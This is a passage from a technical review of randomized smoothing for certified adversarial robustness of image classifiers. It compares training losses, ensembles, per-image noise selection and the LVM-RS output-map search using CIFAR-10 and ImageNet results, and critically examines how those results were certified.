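For a small r, this is close to −log p̄(x) + r‖∇p̄(x)‖/p̄(x), where p̄ is the smoothed probability, so SmoothAdv penalises the slope of the smoothed function relative to its value. Delattre and colleagues cite it, together with noise training, as a way to enforce a low Lipschitz constant. However, the smoothed function can be flat while the base network is steep, because fast oscillations in the base output cancel in the average. The output variance is at least σ² times the squared gradient of the smoothed function, so a low output variance limits the smoothed slope, but the converse does not hold. Better certified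 accuracy with SmoothAdv is therefore no evidence of a lower output variance.

MACER, a 2020 method by Zhai and colleagues, directly maximises an approximation of the certified radius. The approximation replaces the votes in Cohen and colleagues' formula with averaged probabilities. The loss contains no explicit penalty on gradients or variance.

### Certified accuracy with the different losses

Jeong and Shin compared these methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set, using a 110-layer network, 100,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001. The average certified radius in the table counts misclassified images as zero. The other columns give certified accuracy in percent at σ = 0.5. The stability and SmoothAdv rows use the settings that gave the highest average radius among those Jeong and Shin evaluated.

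| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.525 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| Stability | 0.521 | 60.6 | 41.4 | 23.9 | 9.6 |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 0.725 | 64.8 | 50.9 | 36.4 | 22.8 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.737 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 27.0 |
| MACER | 0.691 | 64.2 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 20.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.717 | 53.1 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 29.1 |

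With λ = 10, the consistency penalty lowered accuracy at radius 0 by less than one point and raised it at radius 1 by more than 14 points. Doubling λ lowered accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones. Stability training also penalises disagreement, but it did not improve the average radius over noise training. Jeong and Shin attribute this to the fact that it requires the network to do well on both clean and noisy images.

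The gains held at other noise levels. At σ = 0.25, the consistency penalty raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.2% to 57.6%, while accuracy at radius 0 fell from 76.6% to 75.9%. At σ = 1 with λ = 10, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 21.6% to 29.2%. Adding the penalty to the best SmoothAdv network at that noise level raised its average radius from 0.785 to 0.799. Two smaller architectures at σ = 0.5 also improved by a third or more over noise training.

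On ImageNet the effect was smaller. Jeong and Shin tested 500 images, so differences of one or two points mean little.

| Training, ImageNet at σ = 1 | Average radius | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.875 | 44 | 33 | 19 | 12 |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 1.008 | 41 | 34 | 25 | 18 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.040 | 40 | 34 | 27 | 20 |

The consistency penalty's main advantage over SmoothAdv was shorter training time. On one graphics card, training a CIFAR-10 network took 4.6 hours with noise only, 8.7 with the consistency penalty, 14.1 with MACER and 23.1 with SmoothAdv.

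More precise sampling cannot explain these gains. With 100,000 votes, removing all sampling error would enlarge the radius by about 1% at p1 = 0.9 and 2% at p1 = 0.99. The consistency penalty with λ = 10 enlarged the average radius on CIFAR-10 by 38%. For an image's radius to grow that much, for example from σ to 1.38σ, its true p1 must rise from 0.84 to 0.92. The penalty must therefore have changed the true p1 values, as the formula σM/s would predict if the penalty lowered s proportionally more than M.

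Jeong and Shin's direct evidence on output variation is a set of histograms, for one MNIST image under 10,000 noise vectors, of the gap in log-probability between the correct class and its strongest rival. With the consistency penalty, the gaps were smaller than with the other methods but varied less. MACER produced much larger gaps that varied over a much wider range. Since MACER also certifies far more than noise training does, this suggests that low absolute variance is not necessary for strong certification, though one image is weak evidence. Jeong and Shin report certified accuracies without output variances or gradient norms, so their comparison cannot show how much of each gain came from lower variation and how much from larger margins.

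### Averaging several networks

An ensemble lowers variance without any penalty. Horváth and colleagues trained k networks that differed only in their random seeds, averaged their raw scores on each noisy copy, and smoothed the result. Suppose that each network's margin has variance v and that the margins of any two networks have covariance ζv. The variance of the average margin is then the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

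v · (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k.

As k grows, this variance falls toward ζv, while the mean margin stays the same. An ensemble therefore improves the ratio M/s, whereas shrinking the scores doesn't. If ζ were 0.5, the radius σM/s would be 22% larger for three networks than for one, 35% larger for ten and 41% larger for infinitely many. If the mean margin is negative, lower variance makes the correct class lose more often.

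Horváth and colleagues also derived a bound that does not assume a Gaussian distribution, by applying Chebyshev's inequality to the margin over each rival. If the margin over rival i has mean Mᵢ and variance sᵢ², then

p1 ≥ 1 − Σᵢ sᵢ²/Mᵢ².

In their version, sᵢ² includes differences between training runs as well as the effect of the noise, so their bound describes the average over many possible ensembles. A bound for one trained ensemble would use only the variance due to noise and that ensemble's own mean margins.

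Horváth and colleagues estimated the variance itself, which the comparisons of training losses did not. Using 50 noise-trained networks with 20 layers on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, they found that the variance of the margin fell markedly as the ensemble grew. With 1,000 noisy copies of their example image, going from one network to 50 increased the expected certified radius by 191%. Keeping one network and taking 50 times as many copies, which requires the same number of network evaluations, increased it by only 28%. More copies only bring the estimate closer to the single network's true radius, while the ensemble has a larger true radius. The difference is greatest for images near a decision boundary, so 191% is not typical.

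The next table gives their results for ten of the 110-layer networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, with 100,000 noisy copies.

| Training | Networks | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 10.8 |
| Noise only | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 22.4 |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 26.2 |
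| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 28.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 30.4 |

The ensemble increased the average radius by 21% for noise training, 7% for consistency training and 3% for SmoothAdv. Consistency training and SmoothAdv would be expected to gain less if they had already removed part of the variation that averaging removes, but the table does not prove this. A single network trained with the consistency penalty also had a larger average radius than an ensemble of ten noise-trained networks. On ImageNet at σ = 1, an ensemble of three SmoothAdv networks raised the average radius from 1.011 to 1.065.

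Extra parameters do not explain the whole effect, since under noise training three of the 20-layer networks outperformed one 110-layer network, though together they had 47% as many parameters. Most of the improvement came from the first three to five networks. Stopping early when the first few networks agree on a noisy copy also saves computation. With ten consistency-trained networks at σ = 0.25, stopping when the first two agreed kept 81% of the gain in average radius and made certification about three times faster.

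Averaging k networks partly cancels their gradients where they point in different directions, which lowers the mean squared gradient and with it the Gaussian Poincaré bound. The average is at most as steep as the steepest network, but averaging may not lower L, because the gradients do not cancel if all the networks are steepest at the same point and in the same direction. Horváth and colleagues did not need the Gaussian Poincaré bound, because they could estimate the variance from the outputs.

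### Training a network to choose the noise level

The training losses and ensembles above date from 2019 to 2021 and use one noise level for all images. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, trained a second network to choose σ for each image. The formula σM/s suggests why this choice could matter. If the margin were affine, s would be proportional to σ, so σ would cancel and every noise level would give the same radius. Real scores are nonlinear, and when Sun and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 test images at several noise levels, the level with the largest radius varied widely between images.

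To train the second network, they label each training image with the noise level that gives the largest certified radius, estimated from only 100 noisy copies per level. The training target is based on the radius, not on a gradient or a variance. They also smooth the second network and certify a radius within which its choice stays constant, because an attacker could try to change the chosen noise level instead of the class at test time. The final radius is the smaller of this one and the classifier's, and each certificate gets half of the failure probability α.

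Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at radius 0.75 and 15.7% at radius 1, in relative terms, compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input. On ImageNet the gains were 8.6% at radius 0.5, 17.1% at radius 1 and 9.1% at radius 1.5. The method takes about 60% more computation at test time than ordinary smoothing. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of a low L or a low output variance, because the method changes the noise level.

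Sun and colleagues divide work on base classifiers into methods that train on noisy images, citing papers from 2019 to 2023, and methods that place a denoiser before the classifier. They say diffusion-based denoisers achieve the best certified accuracy at small radii, and they build both of their own networks on such a denoiser.

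## Certification experiments with pre-trained networks

Training changes both a network's average outputs and their variance, so it is hard to tell which change enlarged a radius. Delattre and colleagues proposed Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Randomized Smoothing (LVM-RS), which keeps a pre-trained network fixed and changes only how its scores become class probabilities. It chooses the output map and temperature separately for each image.

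### Choosing an output map for each image

The search covers hardmax, softmax and sparsemax at 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50. Temperature has no effect on hardmax, so this gives 101 different combinations. For each image, the procedure works as follows:

1. Run the network on a first set of noisy copies and store the raw scores.
2. For each combination, convert the scores to probabilities and average them. Use the empirical Bernstein inequality to compute a lower bound for the top class and upper bounds for the others.
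3. Put the bounds into Cohen and colleagues' full radius formula, which uses p1 and p2, and keep the combination with the largest radius.
4. Run the network on a fresh set of copies, apply the chosen combination, and return the class and its radius.

Only the first and last steps run the network, so the search adds little time. The last step needs fresh copies because the winning combination's first result may have been due to lucky draws.

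### Margin against variance

Delattre and colleagues use a score that varies symmetrically around a tie to illustrate how hardmax increases variance. Thresholding the score at 1/2 to get a vote raises the variance to 1/4, which is a 300-fold increase for a score spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55.

When the classes are not tied, thresholding can increase the certified radius despite raising the variance. Suppose there are two classes, and the top class's probability is roughly Gaussian with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.05. Thresholding raises the variance from 0.0025 to 0.13, but also raises the mean from 0.55 to 0.84. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the certified radius grows from 0.12σ to 0.95σ.

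A softer map gives a larger radius when the top class wins clearly on some copies and loses narrowly on others. If the top class has probability 0.9 on 60% of the copies and 0.45 on the rest, it gets 60% of the votes but has an average probability of 0.72. Without sampling error, the radius is 0.25σ using votes and 0.58σ using probabilities. In both examples, most of the difference in radius comes from the averages, so a larger radius after changing the map is not by itself evidence of lower variance.

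The generalised sparsemax, whose outputs sum to a chosen total r, also affects the margin. Its algorithm sorts the scores in decreasing order and finds the largest k for which r + k·zₖ exceeds the sum of the first k scores, where zₖ is the kth score. It then subtracts r from that sum, divides the result by k, subtracts this value from every score, and sets negative results to zero. The scores (2, 1.5, 0) become (0.75, 0.25, 0) for r = 1 and (1.75, 1.25, 0) for r = 3. The margin is 0.5 in both cases, but the limit that smoothing places on the slope is proportional to r, so the larger total weakens the certificate. For the scores (5, 2, 0), the margin grows from 1 to 3, in proportion to r, so the larger total does not weaken the certificate.

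The paper plots certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for several values of r and concludes that the usual r = 1 gives only one of many possible robustness profiles. Since a larger r acts like a higher temperature, LVM-RS can cover the same choices by searching over temperatures.

### Results with a diffusion denoiser

The baseline, a 2023 system by Carlini and colleagues, cleans each noisy copy with a single step of a diffusion model, then classifies the result with a vision transformer, a common type of image network. It averages the votes and bounds the average with the Clopper–Pearson method. The diffusion model and the classifier can both be existing networks that weren't trained for smoothing. In Sun and colleagues' version for ImageNet, the diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million.

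Delattre and colleagues ran both methods at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 with α = 0.001, using 100,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet. The table gives the best certified accuracy, in percent, over the three noise levels.

| Radius | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, LVM-RS | ImageNet, baseline | ImageNet, LVM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.72 | 88.49 | 79.88 | 80.66 |
| 0.25 | 74.41 | 76.21 | – | – |
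| 0.5 | 58.25 | 60.22 | 69.57 | 69.84 |
| 0.75 | 40.96 | 43.76 | – | – |
| 1.0 | 29.91 | 32.35 | 51.55 | 53.85 |
| 1.5 | – | – | 36.04 | 36.04 |
| 2.0 | – | – | 25.53 | 27.43 |
| 3.0 | – | – | 14.01 | 14.31 |

The search increased the time per image from 7.10 to 7.11 seconds on CIFAR-10 and by about half a second on ImageNet. On an older network from Salman and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 62.42% to 63.43%.

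Some of the ImageNet differences are too small to mean much. Nearly all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 999, so the 0.3-point gain at radius 3 is three images and the gain at radius 1 is 23. The exceptions are the LVM-RS figures at radii 0 and 0.5, which may come from a different set of images.

The first of two ablations compares the radii from Bernstein's and Hoeffding's inequalities on 1,000 ImageNet images at σ = 1. It omits the baseline's Clopper–Pearson method because that applies only to votes. The second varies the map and temperature for a single ImageNet image, for which softmax and sparsemax at well-chosen temperatures give a larger radius than hardmax. Neither ablation changes the radius formula while keeping the votes.

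### How much of the gain comes from lower variance

LVM-RS differs from the baseline in its output map, its confidence bound and possibly its radius formula. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, which the baseline normally follows, replaces p2 with 1 − p1. Delattre and colleagues write that they computed certified accuracies with the full formula, but they do not say whether they also used it for the baseline.

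A comparison with Sun and colleagues, who measured the same kind of system with Cohen and colleagues' procedure, suggests that it does not. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5.

| σ | Baseline, Sun and colleagues (10,000 copies) | Baseline, Delattre and colleagues (100,000 copies) | LVM-RS (100,000 copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57.02 | 58.25 | 60.22 |
| 0.5 | 49.46 | 50.43 | 55.48 |
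| 1 | 32.17 | 33.08 | 43.19 |

The two baseline columns differ by about one point, as expected with ten times as many copies. If Delattre and colleagues had used the full formula for the baseline, the gap should have widened with σ, because more noise spreads the votes over more classes. The gain from LVM-RS does grow with σ, from 2 points to 10.

Sampling error is too small to explain the gain. For an image with a true radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5, removing all sampling error from 100,000 votes would enlarge the certified radius by about 1.5%. That would add about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, judging by how quickly the baseline's accuracy falls as the radius grows. The actual gain is 5 points, which corresponds to a radius about 25% larger. At σ = 1, perfect sampling would also add about 0.4 points, but the actual gain is 10 points.

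The results at radius 0 support the same conclusion. At σ = 0.5, LVM-RS raised accuracy at this radius from 74.11% to 79.79%. With 100,000 copies, the baseline can certify any class that receives at least 50.5% of the votes, so few images can have failed only because of sampling error. The additional images must mostly be ones where the correct class lacks a majority of the votes or where a different output map changes the ranking of the classes.

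Sampling error matters more on ImageNet, with only 10,000 copies. Eliminating it would add about one point at radius 1, where LVM-RS gained 2.3. Bernstein's inequality could recover only part of that point, because its second term remains even when the variance is zero.

Delattre and colleagues compared the two formulas directly, using the same outputs and Bernstein bound for both. Going by the ratios of the listed values, which seem to lack the factor σ/2, the full formula gave no increase at σ = 0.25, but increases of 4% at σ = 0.3, 26% at σ = 0.4 and 117% at σ = 0.5. The change of formula alone can therefore produce gains of the size reported for LVM-RS. Separating its contribution from that of the new averages would require testing the full formula on the baseline's votes.

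### The ImageNet result at radius 3

The Bernstein bound's limit of 2.92σ applies to the ImageNet experiment, which used 10,000 copies and noise levels up to σ = 1. LVM-RS as described should therefore have certified no images at radius 3, but the paper reports that it certified 14.31%.

The calculation may have used a slightly different bound. The largest entry in the comparison of formulas is 5.89, slightly above the stated bound's maximum of 5.83, even without the factor σ/2. This value matches a bound with ln(1/α) in place of ln(2/α), but that change raises the limit only to 2.95σ when the factor is included.

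The baseline can reach radius 3 because Clopper–Pearson allows radii up to 3.20σ, though it needs at least 9,997 of the 10,000 votes to do so. The LVM-RS result at radius 3 would be possible if the program switched to Clopper–Pearson whenever it selected hardmax. Such a switch might also explain the exact tie at radius 1.5. At σ = 0.5 the Bernstein bound stops at 1.46, but a program that used votes and Clopper–Pearson for both methods could easily certify the same number of images with each. The paper does not mention such a switch, and its result at radius 3 does not follow from the method it describes.

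### Certifying the choice as well as the classifier

LVM-RS selects one smoothed classifier at x, and Delattre and colleagues state the guarantee for that classifier: its answer is constant within the certified radius. But an attacker changes the input before the procedure runs, so LVM-RS may select a different classifier, which the certificate does not cover.

Suppose that the procedure can choose only between votes and softmax probabilities. On 64% of the noisy copies, class A beats class B by 0.51 to 0.49, and on the rest it loses by 0.12 to 0.88. With votes, A wins with 64% and a radius of 0.36σ. With softmax probabilities, B wins with an average of 0.63 and a radius of 0.33σ. A's radius is larger, so the procedure selects votes and certifies A within 0.36σ. If a flat boundary separates the copies A wins from the copies it loses, moving the input 0.02σ toward the losing side makes B's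 radius larger. The procedure then selects softmax and returns B, although the input has moved only about a twentieth of the certified distance.

The whole procedure still has a provable robustness guarantee, at least when the averages are exact. The lead of a class under a given map is defined here as σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of its average and Φ⁻¹ of the highest average among the other classes. A positive lead is the certified radius. Moving the input by a distance d changes every lead by at most d, and the procedure returns the class with the largest lead across all maps. Its answer therefore stays the same as long as d is less than half the gap between the returned class's largest lead and the largest lead of any other class. If all maps agree on the class, no other class has a positive lead, and the procedure is robust to at least half the radius that LVM-RS reports. If they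 disagree, the guaranteed distance can be close to zero, as in the example.

The same problem arises when a method chooses the noise level for each input. Sun and colleagues review several earlier attempts to solve it. Wang and colleagues (2021) and Alfarra and colleagues (2022) stored a region around each test input and kept the noise level constant inside it. The answer then depends on which inputs came before, and inputs can't be processed in parallel. Súkeník and colleagues (2022) showed that proofs based on Cohen and colleagues' worst-case argument allow the noise level to vary only slightly between inputs.

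Sun and colleagues (2025) solve this problem by certifying the choice of noise level as well as the classifier's prediction. Within the smaller of the two certified radii, the procedure behaves exactly like one with a fixed noise level, and it does not matter how the choice varies further away. Splitting α equally between the two certificates shortens the classifier's radius only slightly, by about 0.3% at an observed vote share of 0.9 with 10,000 copies.

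Sun and colleagues' theorem also allows a different classifier for each choice, which they used to select between separately trained networks. The theorem could therefore cover a choice between output maps if a smoothed network made that choice, but they did not test this.

The larger drawback is that the choice may have a smaller certified radius than the classifier. On ImageNet, the denoiser system with a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1. Sun and colleagues' system, which chose between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 and used a classifier fine-tuned for this purpose, certified 60.6% and 48.0%. It did better at radius 2, certifying 17.0% while the fixed σ of 0.5 certified none. A fixed σ of 1 certified 24.0% at radius 2 but only 47.8% at radius 0.5. The reported results for LVM-RS show no comparable loss because they do not include a certificate for the choice.

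### Tighter confidence bounds for many classes

Delattre and colleagues' 2025 follow-up, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, combines the full radius formula with a new way of dividing α, called the class partitioning method.

The method first uses votes on 100 noisy copies of the input to sort the classes into groups. The class with the most votes and the runner-up each form their own group, and all other classes share a third. As long as the shared group has more votes than the runner-up, the class with the most votes in it moves to its own group. For example, with votes of 50, 20, 12, 8, 6 and 4, the shared group starts with 30 votes. Moving out the class with 12 leaves 18, which is fewer than the runner-up's 20, so the sorting stops with four groups.

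The method then draws 10,000 fresh copies and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each group, with α divided by the number of groups. The largest upper bound replaces p2 in the formula. This is valid because no class can be more probable than its group. On ImageNet, the method typically needed three to five groups, so it divided α by three to five instead of by 1,000. If the true probabilities in the example match the first 100 votes, the radius is about 0.37σ with four groups and 0.36σ with 1,000 separate classes. Without sampling error, it would be 0.42σ.

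If separate copies determined the top class, splitting α into two halves is enough. The certificate is then valid whenever the lower bound for the top class and the upper bound for the true runner-up both hold, because the largest upper bound is at least as large as the true p2. Errors in the other classes' bounds don't invalidate it. The follow-up criticises two earlier papers for using this split, on the grounds that the bounds for all classes must hold at once, but the certificate doesn't require that. Dividing α among all classes or groups is also safe, but it makes the bounds slightly looser than necessary.

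LVM-RS uses the full α for each confidence bound and picks the top class from the same noisy copies of the input it uses for the certificate. Its true failure probability may therefore be about twice the stated α, and higher when several classes are nearly tied.

Delattre and colleagues tested the partitioning method on 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using networks trained with noise. They compared it with the standard Clopper–Pearson certificate, which needs only p1, and with the full formula, dividing α among all classes. The results are reported only as curves, without numerical values. At high noise levels, where the votes are spread over many classes, the full formula certified more images than the standard certificate despite this division. At low noise levels, the standard certificate did better. The partitioning method stayed close to the better of the two and was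 sometimes ahead of both at intermediate levels.

All three methods used the same kind of hard votes, so output variance cannot explain the differences. The full formula's advantage at high noise levels supports the view that it also produced much of LVM-RS's gain, although that gain was measured on different networks.

### A certificate from an estimated Lipschitz constant

The follow-up's second contribution is a radius that uses both the average output and the base network's Lipschitz constant L. Where the average is p, the slope of Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score is at most

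L · P(ramp) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

Here φ is the density of the standard Gaussian, and P(ramp) is the probability that a noisy copy is in the ramp, the region where the worst-case score is linear with slope L. The paper uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from optimal control, to prove that the ramp is the worst case. It finds the ramp's position numerically and uses the standard radius if the search fails.

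For a class with a majority, the new radius is Φ⁻¹(p1) divided by the largest value of this bound within a chosen distance of x. For σ = 0.5 and L = 0.8, using the bound at x gives radii of 0.77 at p1 = 0.9 and 1.33 at p1 = 0.99, which exceed Cohen and colleagues' 0.64 and 1.16. They are smaller than the 0.80 and 1.41 obtained by following the ramp to the boundary, because the new radius applies the slope at x to the whole distance.

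The experiment used LiResNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network, trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5 and smoothed with σ = 0.12. Delattre and colleagues compared the standard certified accuracy, the certified accuracy computed with the new radius, and the accuracy under a 40-step attack. The new radius gave a certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under attack than the standard one did. They attribute part of the usual gap between certified and observed robustness to the standard certificate ignoring L.

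The curve based on the new radius is not a certificate, as the paper acknowledges, because it relies on an estimate of L found by searching for the steepest slope near each image. The search covered a distance of 0.15, while the noise vectors at σ = 0.12 have a typical length of 6.6. The accuracy under attack also overstates robustness, because the attack did not target the smoothed classifier. Since both estimates may exceed the true robustness, the new curve being closer to the accuracy under attack is weak evidence about the cause of the gap.

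The next table compares the slopes found by searching with the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

| Network | Training noise | Steepest slope found | Product of layer constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.12 | 11 | 13 |
| LiResNet | 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.12 | 27 | 1.0 × 10¹² |
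| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 25 | 3.2 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

In both networks, the slope was lower when the training noise was higher. For the ordinary ResNet, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants does not follow this trend and is too large to be useful. Multiplying the constants assumes that each layer stretches its input most in the direction of the previous layer's output. In a randomly initialised linear network with 110 layers, Delattre and colleagues found a product of about 260,000 and a true constant of practically zero.

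For LiResNet, the product of the layer constants is close enough to the estimated slope to be useful. With L = 6 and σ = 0.12, the new formula would enlarge the radius of a class with probability near one half by about 8%, compared with 18% for the paper's illustrative estimate of 4. Unlike the 18%, the 8% would be guaranteed, provided the layer constants are correct.

Delattre and colleagues write that the lower slopes also reduce the output variance and so tighten the confidence bounds. They did not measure the variance, and the Gaussian Poincaré inequality does not show whether it fell. For the ResNet trained and smoothed with noise of 0.5, σL would be about 9.5, far above the 1/2 at which the Lipschitz bound stops being informative.

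### Published certified accuracies

Pre-trained denoisers do best at small radii, while older networks trained for smoothing still do better at larger ones. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent. The denoiser row shows Sun and colleagues' measurements with 10,000 copies per image. The first two rows use the best noise level for each radius, and the last two use σ = 0.5 at every radius.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
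|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser and classifier, 2023 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 28.58 | 11.22 |
| LVM-RS on the same kind of system | 88.49 | 60.22 | 32.35 | – |
| Consistency training (λ = 20), 2020 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 27.0 |
| Ten SmoothAdv networks, 2021 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 30.4 |

At radius 0.5, Chen and colleagues' smoothed diffusion classifier scores 70.7% on its 512 images, well above all four, but it requires far more computation per noisy copy.

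The pattern on ImageNet is similar. At radius 1, LVM-RS was about 20 points ahead of a SmoothAdv network with σ = 1. The two were level at radius 2, and the SmoothAdv network was 6 points ahead at radius 3.
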